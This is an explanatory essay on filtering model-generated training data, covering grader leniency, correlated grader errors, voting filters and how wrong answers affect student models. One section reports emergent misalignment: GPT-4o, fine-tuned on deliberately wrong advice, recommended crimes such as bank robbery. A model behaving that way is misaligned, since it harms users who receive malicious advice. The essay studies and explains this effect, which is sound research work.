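The new models, called AlpaGasus, were better at chat. GPT-4 compared them with models trained on the full data, using 730 instructions from four test sets, and preferred AlpaGasus on every set. Three people also compared the larger models' answers to 160 prompts, with the majority deciding each result. AlpaGasus had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. It won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, which would rarely happen by chance.

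Standard tests showed much smaller differences. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models, including one trained on an equally large random sample:

| Test | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

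The filtered examples beat the random ones on every test, so ChatGPT's scores were somewhat informative. But the gains over the full data were slight, amounting on HumanEval to about one of the test's 164 problems.

The filter was meant to select accurate answers, but it lowered the score on MMLU, which depends most on factual knowledge, from 40.86 to 38.78. The larger model's score also fell, from 47.89 to 46.12. The 43,000 discarded examples may have contained more useful facts than false ones, or the student may simply have benefited from training on more examples.

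Most of the discarded answers were probably not wrong. When Chen and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 4.0, about 39,000 examples passed, so roughly 30,000 of the rejected answers had scored 4 out of 5. The 4.5 cut-off also rejected about 80% of Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people at the software company Databricks, and it is hard to believe that so many of those were false. ChatGPT's accuracy scores seem to have also reflected thoroughness and polish.

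*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) helps explain why half a point made such a difference. It tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. The better response often scored above 8 out of 10, but the worse one scored only slightly lower, and a grader's scores for the same response varied from run to run. When scores are clustered near the top of the scale, a small change in the cut-off adds or removes thousands of examples.

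The AlpaGasus filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82% of the whole set. Chen and colleagues link this to the model's weaker coding. A pharmacy that had made sure its data covered rare medicines would need to check that coverage again after filtering.

### How much a filter can improve the data

The benefit of a filter depends on the share of correct answers it passes, *a*, and the share of wrong answers it passes, *b*. If a share *c* of the answers was correct at the start, the share that is correct after filtering is

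*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

Suppose that 58% of 1,000 answers are correct, as in the Self-Instruct audit, and consider two hypothetical graders:

| Grader | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Correct share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of correct and 40% of wrong answers | 522 | 168 | 76% |
| Passes 90% of correct and 80% of wrong answers | 522 | 336 | 61% |

The lenient grader discards 142 answers but raises the correct share by only 3 points. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*, the share of correct answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. The stricter grader more than doubles these odds, while the lenient one raises them by an eighth. To raise the correct share from 58% to 95%, a grader that passes 90% of the correct answers could pass no more than 6.5% of the wrong ones.

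Leniency is especially damaging in a training filter because it lets wrong answers through. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses a language model to mark answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, found that the model's main error was accepting answers that human markers rejected. The paper calls this the preferable kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models, which may be true because every model gets the same lenient marking.

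*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite tendency in legal questions. The paper's grader passed 85% of the GPT-4o answers that people judged correct and only 3% of those they judged wrong. At those rates, filtering would raise the share of correct answers in the example above from 58% to 97%. But each of these questions came with an official answer, which a newly generated question would not have. The human raters used the official answers, and the grader probably did too.

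Adding a second grader helps only if its mistakes differ from the first grader's. If each grader passes 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and an answer is kept only when both pass it, independent mistakes raise the correct share from 76% with one grader to 87% with two. If both graders make exactly the same mistakes, the share stays at 76%.

### Mistakes that graders share with generators

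Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the exam's answer key, since two models that both answered correctly would then appear to share a mistake.

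Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also graded weaker models against strong models' answers. This made the weaker models look more accurate than they were, because the strong models had made some of the same mistakes. A developer who uses a larger model to filter a small generator's answers can expect the same problem.

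*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that graders favour models similar to themselves.

A panel of graders therefore gives less protection than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten graders from five small open models, each with two different prompts, and had them choose the better of two responses. The correlation between two graders' errors, ρ, averaged 0.206. For a panel of *n* graders, they estimate the equivalent number of independent graders as

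*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent graders.

Strong graders can still be the better choice. A majority of these three models picked the right response in 93.3% of cases, while a mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones, whose errors overlapped much less, was right in 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better. On both datasets, the graders chose between two responses, so the correlations between their errors may differ for a filter that judges whether a single answer is true.

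Using a different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, although some of these may reflect unclear marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

The problem is worst on questions that the grader can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financially trained analysts label 1,200 model responses to 200 questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They then compared these labels with several graders' verdicts. The table gives the agreement for three of the graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

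| Grader | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Same, with its own reference answer | Same, with a human reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The last three columns cover the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain the poor grading. The graders marked these answers reasonably well when they had a correct answer for comparison. Across all questions, the small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did without one (0.63 against 0.48).

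Graders also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. The difference was especially large when they had no reference answer or used one they had written.

### Giving the grader something to compare

A reference answer helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular chat test, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, graders rejected many correct answers. Model-written references that people had verified worked about as well as human-written ones, so a developer can use a model to do some of the writing, but experts still need to check the answers.

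If the generator wrote the answer from a document, the grader can use the document too, as the entailment checks on grounded data do. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this helps. They scored three graders by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source texts and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The worst grader with the source texts therefore scored higher than the best one without them, although the graders' prices differed at least tenfold.

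The two hypothetical graders above have balanced accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. With a source text, the data might therefore be roughly 76% correct instead of 61%.

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a system was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its retrieved passages did not contain the answer. A grader given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the grader identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

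The material given to the grader has to suit the task. A reference answer helped with questions that have a single right answer. For news summaries, giving the grader the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, perhaps because the grader treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. The grader often doesn't need the whole source. With only the most relevant 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, so the pharmacy could supply a few paragraphs of its handbook.

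Some pipelines send a grader's criticisms back to the generator and ask for a better answer. This can make the data worse. In Kumar and colleagues' instruction-following test, a model's first drafts met 84% of the requirements. Its revisions met 70% when they were based on criticisms from a grader without access to the task, 87% when the model was only told to revise, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of failures. A developer whose grader lacks the relevant material would do better to drop doubtful answers than to have them rewritten.

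### Voting over repeated answers

A program can also compare several of the generator's answers to the same question, as the three-out-of-five rule in DS²-Instruct does. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, compared different versions of this idea. Their generator, Qwen3-4B, read two seed questions, then wrote a new question and worked out its answer step by step. This gave each question a target answer. They then tried three filters:

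- **Self-consistency.** The generator answers the finished question several times. The program keeps the question if the most common answer gets at least half of the votes, and uses that answer as the target.
- **Answer-consistency.** The program keeps the question only if the most common answer matches the target that the generator produced while writing it.
- **Reward model.** A model trained to predict which responses people prefer scores each answer, and the question receives the lowest of these scores. The idea is that a clear question shouldn't lead to a terrible answer.

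Yu and colleagues trained a student, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer that matched the target. They tested it on three sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate science questions (GPQA):

| Training data | Questions | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.4 | 10.6 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| No filter | 5,000 | 84.9 | 20.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 53.0 |
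| Self-consistency | 4,034 | 85.2 | 22.5 | 67.8 | 44.9 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 2,419 | 85.7 | 24.4 | 70.5 | 44.4 | 56.2 |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 72.3 | 45.5 | 57.2 |

Every filter improved the average, even though it left the student with fewer questions. Answer-consistency did best, perhaps because the generator had just constructed the problem and so had extra information when it wrote the target. More than half of its gain came from the AMC problems, and the science score rose by only about a point. Yu and colleagues assume that the rejected questions either had wrong targets or were too hard for the model. We can't tell from the test scores which mattered more.

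Open-ended instructions have no final answer to vote on, so the researchers used only the reward model for them. This raised the average score on two chat tests from 53.9 to 54.7. All of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, while scores on the other test fell slightly. A reward model predicts which answers people will like, and those are not always correct.

A vote measures how concentrated the answers are. Suppose the recommended dose of a medicine changed recently and most web pages still give the old one. The generator gives the old dose 45% of the time, the new dose 40% and other answers 15%. Collecting more answers makes the old dose more likely to win the vote. It gets more votes than the new dose about 69% of the time with 100 answers and about 96% with 1,000.

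Whenever the old dose gets the most votes, answer-consistency discards the question if the target is the new dose and keeps it if the target is the old one, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. The self-consistency filter offers some protection because neither dose is likely to reach half of the votes, but it won't help if the generator gives the old dose 55% of the time.

### Preferring questions on which the answers differ

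In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do almost the reverse, favouring instructions to which a model gives varied answers. The model they intend to train answers each instruction five times, with high randomness. They then turn each answer into an embedding of length 1 and calculate two numbers.

The first measure is the spread, *D* = 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the average of the five embeddings. If all the answers are identical, μ has length 1, like each embedding, and *D* is zero. The second, *I*, is the share of the variation outside its main direction. *I* is low if the answers differ along a single line, for instance only in how formal they are, and higher if they differ in several unrelated ways. The final score is 0.6*D* + 0.4*I*. To keep a range of subjects, the program sorts the instructions into 1,000 clusters and takes the highest scorers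 from each.

This is consistent with the voting filters because it has a different purpose. Yu and colleagues need to know whether to trust an answer the generator has just produced, so disagreement is a bad sign. Li and colleagues start with a dataset that already has answers, in one case written by GPT-4, and want to find the examples the student will learn most from. They use the five sampled answers only for scoring and train the student on the stored answer. If the student's own answers vary widely, it may have more to learn from the stored one.

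But the score doesn't measure whether the stored answer is correct. A developer could use disagreement to choose the questions and then check the answers separately. Filters based on the student's existing knowledge also depend on the student, but they test whether it has learned a particular fact.

Li and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers and trained Llama 3 (8B) on them. The model averaged 50.9 across tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, compared with 46.1 when trained on a random 10,000 and 47.2 when trained on all 52,000. When trained on the 10,000 lowest-scoring examples, on which the model's answers were most alike, it averaged 37.9. A developer who keeps only the questions that a student model answers consistently might therefore teach it very little.

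However, the advantage depends heavily on the settings. When Li and colleagues used only *D* or only *I*, the average dropped to about 44, below random selection. Using 200 clusters instead of 1,000 gave an average of 45.2, and using 2,000 gave 45.9, both slightly below random selection.

### Running the code

Developers can test programming answers by running them, rather than relying on a model's opinion. Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers did this with code for graphics chips.

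Suppose an instruction asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the generated function sorts the list and returns the middle item, or the later of the two middle items if the length is even. For the list 3, 1, 2, it correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. The code runs without an error in both cases, so checking that it runs isn't enough. The filter catches the mistake only if one of its tests uses a list of even length and checks for the correct median.

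If the generator also writes the tests, the same mistake can appear in both the code and the tests. The generator might write a test that expects 3, and the faulty function would pass. The expected results therefore need to come from another source, such as a person or an established program. The same applies to mathematics. Yu and colleagues used a program to compare the student's answers with the targets, but a model had written the targets, so an answer that exactly matched a wrong target still earned a reward.

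Most general instruction data contains little that a program can run, and the pharmacy's advice about headaches is one example of text that can't be run. Chen and colleagues searched Alpaca for the names of programming languages and found the 718 programming examples mentioned above, 1.4% of the set.

### Comparison with random selection

Researchers often judge a filter by training one student model on the filtered data and another on the full set. This comparison can be misleading because a smaller set sometimes works better regardless of its contents. Li and colleagues tested three pools of instructions. With all three, Qwen2.5 (7B) did better when trained on 10,000 random examples than on the whole pool, while Llama 3 did worse.

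A random sample of the same size is a fairer comparison, and selection methods often fail to outperform it. Li and colleagues tested seven published selection methods besides their own. With Llama 3 and a pool called WizardLM, random selection beat five of the seven, one of them only barely. Across both models and all three pools, random selection won 14 of the 42 comparisons. It beat SelectIT every time and lost to SuperFiltering every time. The researchers used the recommended settings for all seven methods, so some might have done better if tuned to the data.

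Choosing examples by length alone can also work better than filtering them for accuracy. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, describe an earlier study that selected the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. A model trained on these followed instructions better than AlpaGasus. The tests used in such comparisons may reward long, detailed answers more than accurate ones.

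Moon and colleagues also showed that the training settings can reverse the result. They compared these 1,000 long examples with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had carefully chosen. They trained Llama 2 (7B) on each set with 16 combinations of settings, from two options each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the models on three test sets. Under some settings, the model trained on the long Alpaca examples did better on all three, and under others the model trained on LIMA did.

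Training settings could matter more than the choice of data. Two models trained on the same LIMA examples with different settings answered 180 prompts, and one won 146 times and lost 27. Published studies that trained Llama 2 (7B) on 1,000 examples made from 3 to 15 passes through the data. Three was the most common choice, but the models did much better with 15. Moon and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each dataset before comparing datasets. Under the best settings they found, the long Alpaca examples were arguably better than LIMA, as the original study had reported.

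A developer can measure how well a filter removes wrong answers without training a student. For example, a pharmacist marks 200 generated answers, and the developer runs the filter on them. If 56 answers are wrong and the filter passes 22 of them, it lets through about 39% of wrong answers, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a filter that passes 40% of wrong answers from one that passes 80%.

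## What wrong answers do to the model trained on them

Filtering costs money and removes good examples along with bad ones, so a developer needs to know how much harm the wrong answers would do if left in. Experiments on this have had conflicting results. Student models learned more from wrong solutions than from correct ones in some experiments, while in others bad advice on one subject led a model to recommend crimes. The two small tests described earlier also conflict. Correcting the errors in Donkii's training set barely changed the student model, but Hosen's model became less accurate after training on Gemini's answers.

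### Solutions that end in the wrong answer

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. A larger model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, attempted each training problem 64 times, and a program sorted the attempts by whether the final answer was right. The researchers then trained separate copies of each student on the correct solutions, on the wrong ones and on solutions that people had written. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved:

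| Test | Student | Human solutions | Model's wrong solutions | Model's correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Gemma 2 (2B) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Competition mathematics | Gemma 2 (2B) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Programming | Gemma 2 (2B) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 28 | 45 | 47 |
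| Countdown | Gemma 2 (2B) | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 (8B) | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | – | 18 | 34 |

In every row with human solutions, students trained on the model's wrong solutions scored higher than those trained on the human ones. Some of these leads are small. The two-point lead in competition mathematics amounts to 10 of the test's 500 problems, and Chandra and colleagues report each student's best score during training. The leads in grade-school mathematics are much too large to be luck.

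Training on the wrong solutions beat training on the model's own correct ones only in grade-school mathematics, by one or two points. A difference in difficulty may explain this. The large model made few mistakes at this level, so the researchers had only 594 wrong solutions, presumably to the harder problems, and compared them with a random sample of the correct ones.

In Countdown, the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target number. One wrong step makes the result wrong. Student models trained on correct solutions solved about twice as many puzzles.

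A solution with a wrong final answer can still have mostly sound reasoning. When the researchers read ten of the Gemma model's wrong solutions, six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with the right final answer, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counted the ways to choose four courses from six when the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. It split the choices into three cases and got the first right. The other two counted some choices more than once, but the total happened to be nine, which is correct. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this solution and discard one with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line.

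To see what happens when the reasoning itself is bad, Chandra and colleagues had the large model write solutions full of invented formulas and false theorems. They mixed these with the correct solutions and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the result:

| Share of solutions flawed throughout | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

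The student solved 12% of the problems before training, so training on pure nonsense made it worse. Training on ordinary wrong solutions raised its score to 19%, about the same as training on correct solutions with a quarter of them replaced by nonsense.

### The student's own way of writing

The human solutions were all correct but still taught the students least. Chandra and colleagues think this is because people write differently from language models. They measured the difference with perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

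exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token))

where *P* is the probability that the student gives each token, given the text before it. If the student gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A lower figure means that the student finds the text more predictable.

The researchers had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reword the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the reworded versions raised the small Gemma's score in competition mathematics from 17% to 20%. It raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that model reached with the large model's own correct solutions. Since the content stayed the same, the wording must account for the gains. Predictability is a less certain explanation, because rewording lowered the perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873.

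Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, also found that wording can matter a lot. They had several teacher models answer the same questions in different styles, such as step by step or directly. The teachers could see the right answer and had up to three attempts, so most answers in every style should have been correct. Even so, Qwen2.5 scored between 33.9% and 45.7% on a tool-use test, depending on the teacher and style used for its training answers. In grade-school mathematics, the gap between the best and worst styles was under two points.

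Ren and colleagues choose a style by checking how well it matches the student's own. They show the student one of its own answers to a different question, tell it to follow that style, and measure the perplexity of the candidate answer. With 50 examples per style, the styles chosen this way gave an average score of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average style.

These results make it hard to interpret any experiment that replaces wrong answers with right ones from another source. When Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite the Self-Instruct answers, the model trained on them did 10% better. But the new answers came from a much more capable model and were probably clearer and better organised as well as more accurate, so the 10% does not measure the effect of the errors alone.

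### Advice written to be wrong

In early 2025, Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong advice would have the same effect.

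This OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 new questions, on topics from scuba diving to politics. A response counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

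All the sets of wrong advice caused misalignment, while the copies trained on correct advice behaved normally. When someone asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find.

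To look for the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. One pattern became stronger in every misaligned copy. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in the trained copies. The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When it is then trained to reproduce thousands of pieces of bad advice, the easiest way is to write as the kind of character who gives bad advice, and such characters do other bad things too.

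This explanation depends on the errors having something in common. GPT-4o could have given good advice, but it was instructed to give bad advice and did so 6,000 times. The mistakes in the Alpaca data have no such pattern. A model that miscalculates the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 doesn't seem malicious. The team did not test a dataset of accidental mistakes, but I expect it would have a much weaker effect, if any.

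One of its experiments shows that misalignment can emerge even when the training data contains no deliberately bad text. The team trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. But here too, the training pushed every answer toward inaccuracy.

Misalignment also depended on the share of wrong answers. With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, it appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75% for insecure code. The internal pattern was already noticeably stronger at 5%, when the answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. About 42% of the Self-Instruct answers were unacceptable, well above the 25% for health advice, but those answers were not written to mislead.

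The effect was easy to reverse. Training a misaligned copy on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced its rate of misaligned responses to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore advise developers to concentrate on checking the data they use near the end of training.

### How much wrong data a model can take

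Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in coding, finance, health and law. Their paper contradicts itself about the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data. The abstract states that these amounts "dramatically degrade domain performance" but not moral alignment, while Section 3.1 describes their effects on both as "insignificant".

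The detailed results help to explain the contradiction. A model judged each student's answers to 100 questions per subject. These are the numbers of excellent and of dangerous or harmful answers after training on data with obvious errors:

| Share of wrong answers in the data | Health: excellent | Health: dangerous | Finance: excellent | Finance: dangerous | Law: excellent | Law: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
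| GPT-4o without this training | 92 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| 10% | 42 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 44 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 32 | 7 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 14 | 51 | 6 | 51 | 5 | 37 |
| 90% | 8 | 71 | 2 | 72 | 0 | 87 |

When up to 25% of the training data was wrong, the model gave almost no dangerous answers, which is consistent with section 3.1. But excellent answers became much rarer, as the abstract also reports, and most of the remaining answers were only good.

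Something other than the wrong answers may have made excellent answers rarer. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o as their example of 100% correct data, so they had no model trained only on correct answers. Raising the share of wrong data from 10% to 25% hardly changed the number of excellent answers. If the errors had caused the first drop, more of them should have caused a further one. It seems more likely that the training answers, right or wrong, were plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones and that the model learned to imitate them.

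The paper's results on emergent misalignment are also more reassuring than the OpenAI study's. Models trained on finance data with obvious errors gave malicious answers to unrelated questions 22.5% of the time when 90% of the data was wrong, 9.5% when 75% was wrong, and never when 50% was wrong. Coding errors produced no malicious answers at any share. The OpenAI team found misalignment when 25% of the health data was wrong, but the paper can't settle this disagreement because its table of results repeats the finance figures exactly for health.

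### Why the findings differ

An example can teach a student model the form of an answer, a way of reasoning or a fact, and an error harms some of these more than others. A wrong answer in the right format still teaches the format, which is most of what GPT-3 needed to learn from the Self-Instruct data. A long solution with one mistake still contains many correct steps. But if an answer names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma, the student can't learn the correct fact from it.

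Chandra and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer that found a similar difference between kinds of reasoning error. Models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were very sensitive to logical errors that corrupted every later step.

Whether the errors agree with one another also matters. A student that imitates its data perfectly gives each answer as often as the data does. Suppose 1,000 training examples mention the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and 600 of them get it wrong:

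| The 600 wrong examples | Most common wrong dose | Correct dose | Student's most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 60 different doses | 1% | 40% | Correct |
| All give the same dose | 60% | 40% | Wrong |

A student that always gives its most likely answer is right every time in the first case, even though most of its training examples were wrong, and wrong every time in the second.

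Generated data probably has more errors of the second kind than this suggests, since a generator tends to repeat the same mistakes and other models often make them too. Many facts also appear in only one or two examples, so there may be no correct example to outweigh a wrong one.

How much a student model can gain depends on how capable it is before training. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved 12% of the competition problems before training, so even flawed solutions could improve it. Qwen2.5 (1.5B) already solved 53%, and Chandra and colleagues found that training on any of the solutions helped it little. GPT-4o correctly answered at least 96% of the questions in Ouyang and colleagues' four subjects, so training could barely raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. The early evidence that wrong answers do little harm comes mostly from students that could barely follow instructions.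 A developer who starts with a capable current model should expect less benefit from flawed examples, since the model can already produce answers in the right form.

### True facts that the student doesn't know

Correct answers can also make a student less accurate. This depends on familiarity, the degree to which the student already held the knowledge in an answer before training on it. (Ren and colleagues use the same word for an answer's closeness to what the student would write itself, which is mostly a matter of style in their tests.)

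Gekhman and others reported in 2024 that teaching a model new facts during instruction tuning can encourage it to make up others. Their experiments used short factual questions. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the damage was severe after 20 or more passes through the unfamiliar facts, and that stopping before five passes limited it.

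A likely explanation is that the student learns a habit along with the fact. Suppose the pharmacy's data gives the correct half-life of an obscure medicine that the student learned nothing about in pretraining. The student can't connect the number to anything it already learned, but it can learn to answer questions about half-lives with a confident number, whether or not it has learned the right one.

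Wu and colleagues found that three training passes over long answers were enough to cause harm. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on human-written answers full of niche facts, using between 10% and 100% of the collection. As the amount increased, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. On a second test, about subjects without Wikipedia pages, it fell from 82.2% to 73.8%.

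They then split the training answers into single claims and removed the quarter about which the model was least certain. With these shorter answers, more data made the student more truthful instead of less. But a judge that ignored accuracy rated the student's answers as less helpful, because the niche facts they removed had also taught it to give detail.

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the detail by leaving the answers intact and adding a closing section that listed the uncertain claims. The student models learned to write such a section, but its balanced accuracy in identifying false claims was only between 50% and 55%, when guessing would give 50%.

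### Training on what the student believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training text that is true with training text that the student model itself treats as true. The researchers, at the University of Washington and Stanford, tested three models of about 7 billion parameters each on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The results are clearest for Mistral-7B-Instruct on biographies.

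The researchers prepared the model-written training data in four steps:

1. Mistral wrote ten biographies of each of about 7,200 people, without a source.
2. A model split every biography into single claims, such as a date of birth or the name of a school.
3. A filter removed the claims that it judged to be false.
4. Another model joined the remaining claims into a new biography. If there were none left, the training answer became an apology for not knowing much about the person.

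They compared two filters. One was an entailment check, which kept a claim if the person's Wikipedia page supported it. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activity. The student processes the claim, and the probe takes the list of numbers *h* that represents the last token at a middle layer. It then calculates

*P*(supported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

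The probe learned only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, using claims about 250 other people that the Wikipedia check had already labelled as supported or not. It is given no source when it classifies a new claim, so its answer depends on whatever in the student's activity distinguishes true claims from false ones. The researchers describe this as what the model believes.

Longer biographies tend to contain more errors, so the researchers kept the same number of claims about each person in every version of the data. They then asked the trained models about 932 new people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

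| Training data | Claims that were true | Claims per answer | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered with the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Mistral's text, with claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Mistral's text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Mistral's text, filtered with the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

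The most accurate student was trained on the claims that passed the probe, even though these included more false claims than the set that passed the Wikipedia check. Training on true Wikipedia text produced a less accurate student than either set of claims did.

The researchers think the Wikipedia text contained many facts that Mistral didn't know, so training on it taught Mistral to make claims about unfamiliar people. Removing from this text the claims that the probe rejected raised the student's accuracy by 12 points, even though those claims were presumably all true. Something similar may explain why the probe did better than the Wikipedia check on Mistral's own text. A model that guesses birth years will sometimes be right, and the Wikipedia check keeps those correct guesses, so training on them rewards guessing. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be shorter and less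 specific.

Keeping a random subset of the claims raised accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%, so about half of the total gain (24 of 47 points) did not depend on judging claims. The gain from random selection probably came from shorter training answers, which taught the student to state fewer things and to decline more often.

The gain in accuracy came with a large loss of information. By a rough estimate (the number of claims times the share that were true), each biography from the original Mistral contained about 19 true claims and 44 false ones, while each one from the best student contained about 8 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones. The best student also declined 29% of the requests. This trade-off may be good for medical advice, but a reader who can check the claims might prefer the longer answer.

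The probe with model-written text gave the highest accuracy for all three models on all three kinds of text, though it beat the Wikipedia check by only 0.1 points on Llama 2's plot summaries. In that test, training on the true summaries lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 47.4% to 25.8%. The benefit also carried over between subjects. A Mistral student trained on its own filtered plot summaries reached 68.6% on biographies.

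The method has several limits. The program that labelled the probe's training claims also marked the final answers, so the probe may have learned some of that program's biases along with what the student model represents as true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* acknowledges that student models may decline to answer more often when the question is about someone from a group underrepresented in the pretraining text. The models are also small and old by current standards.

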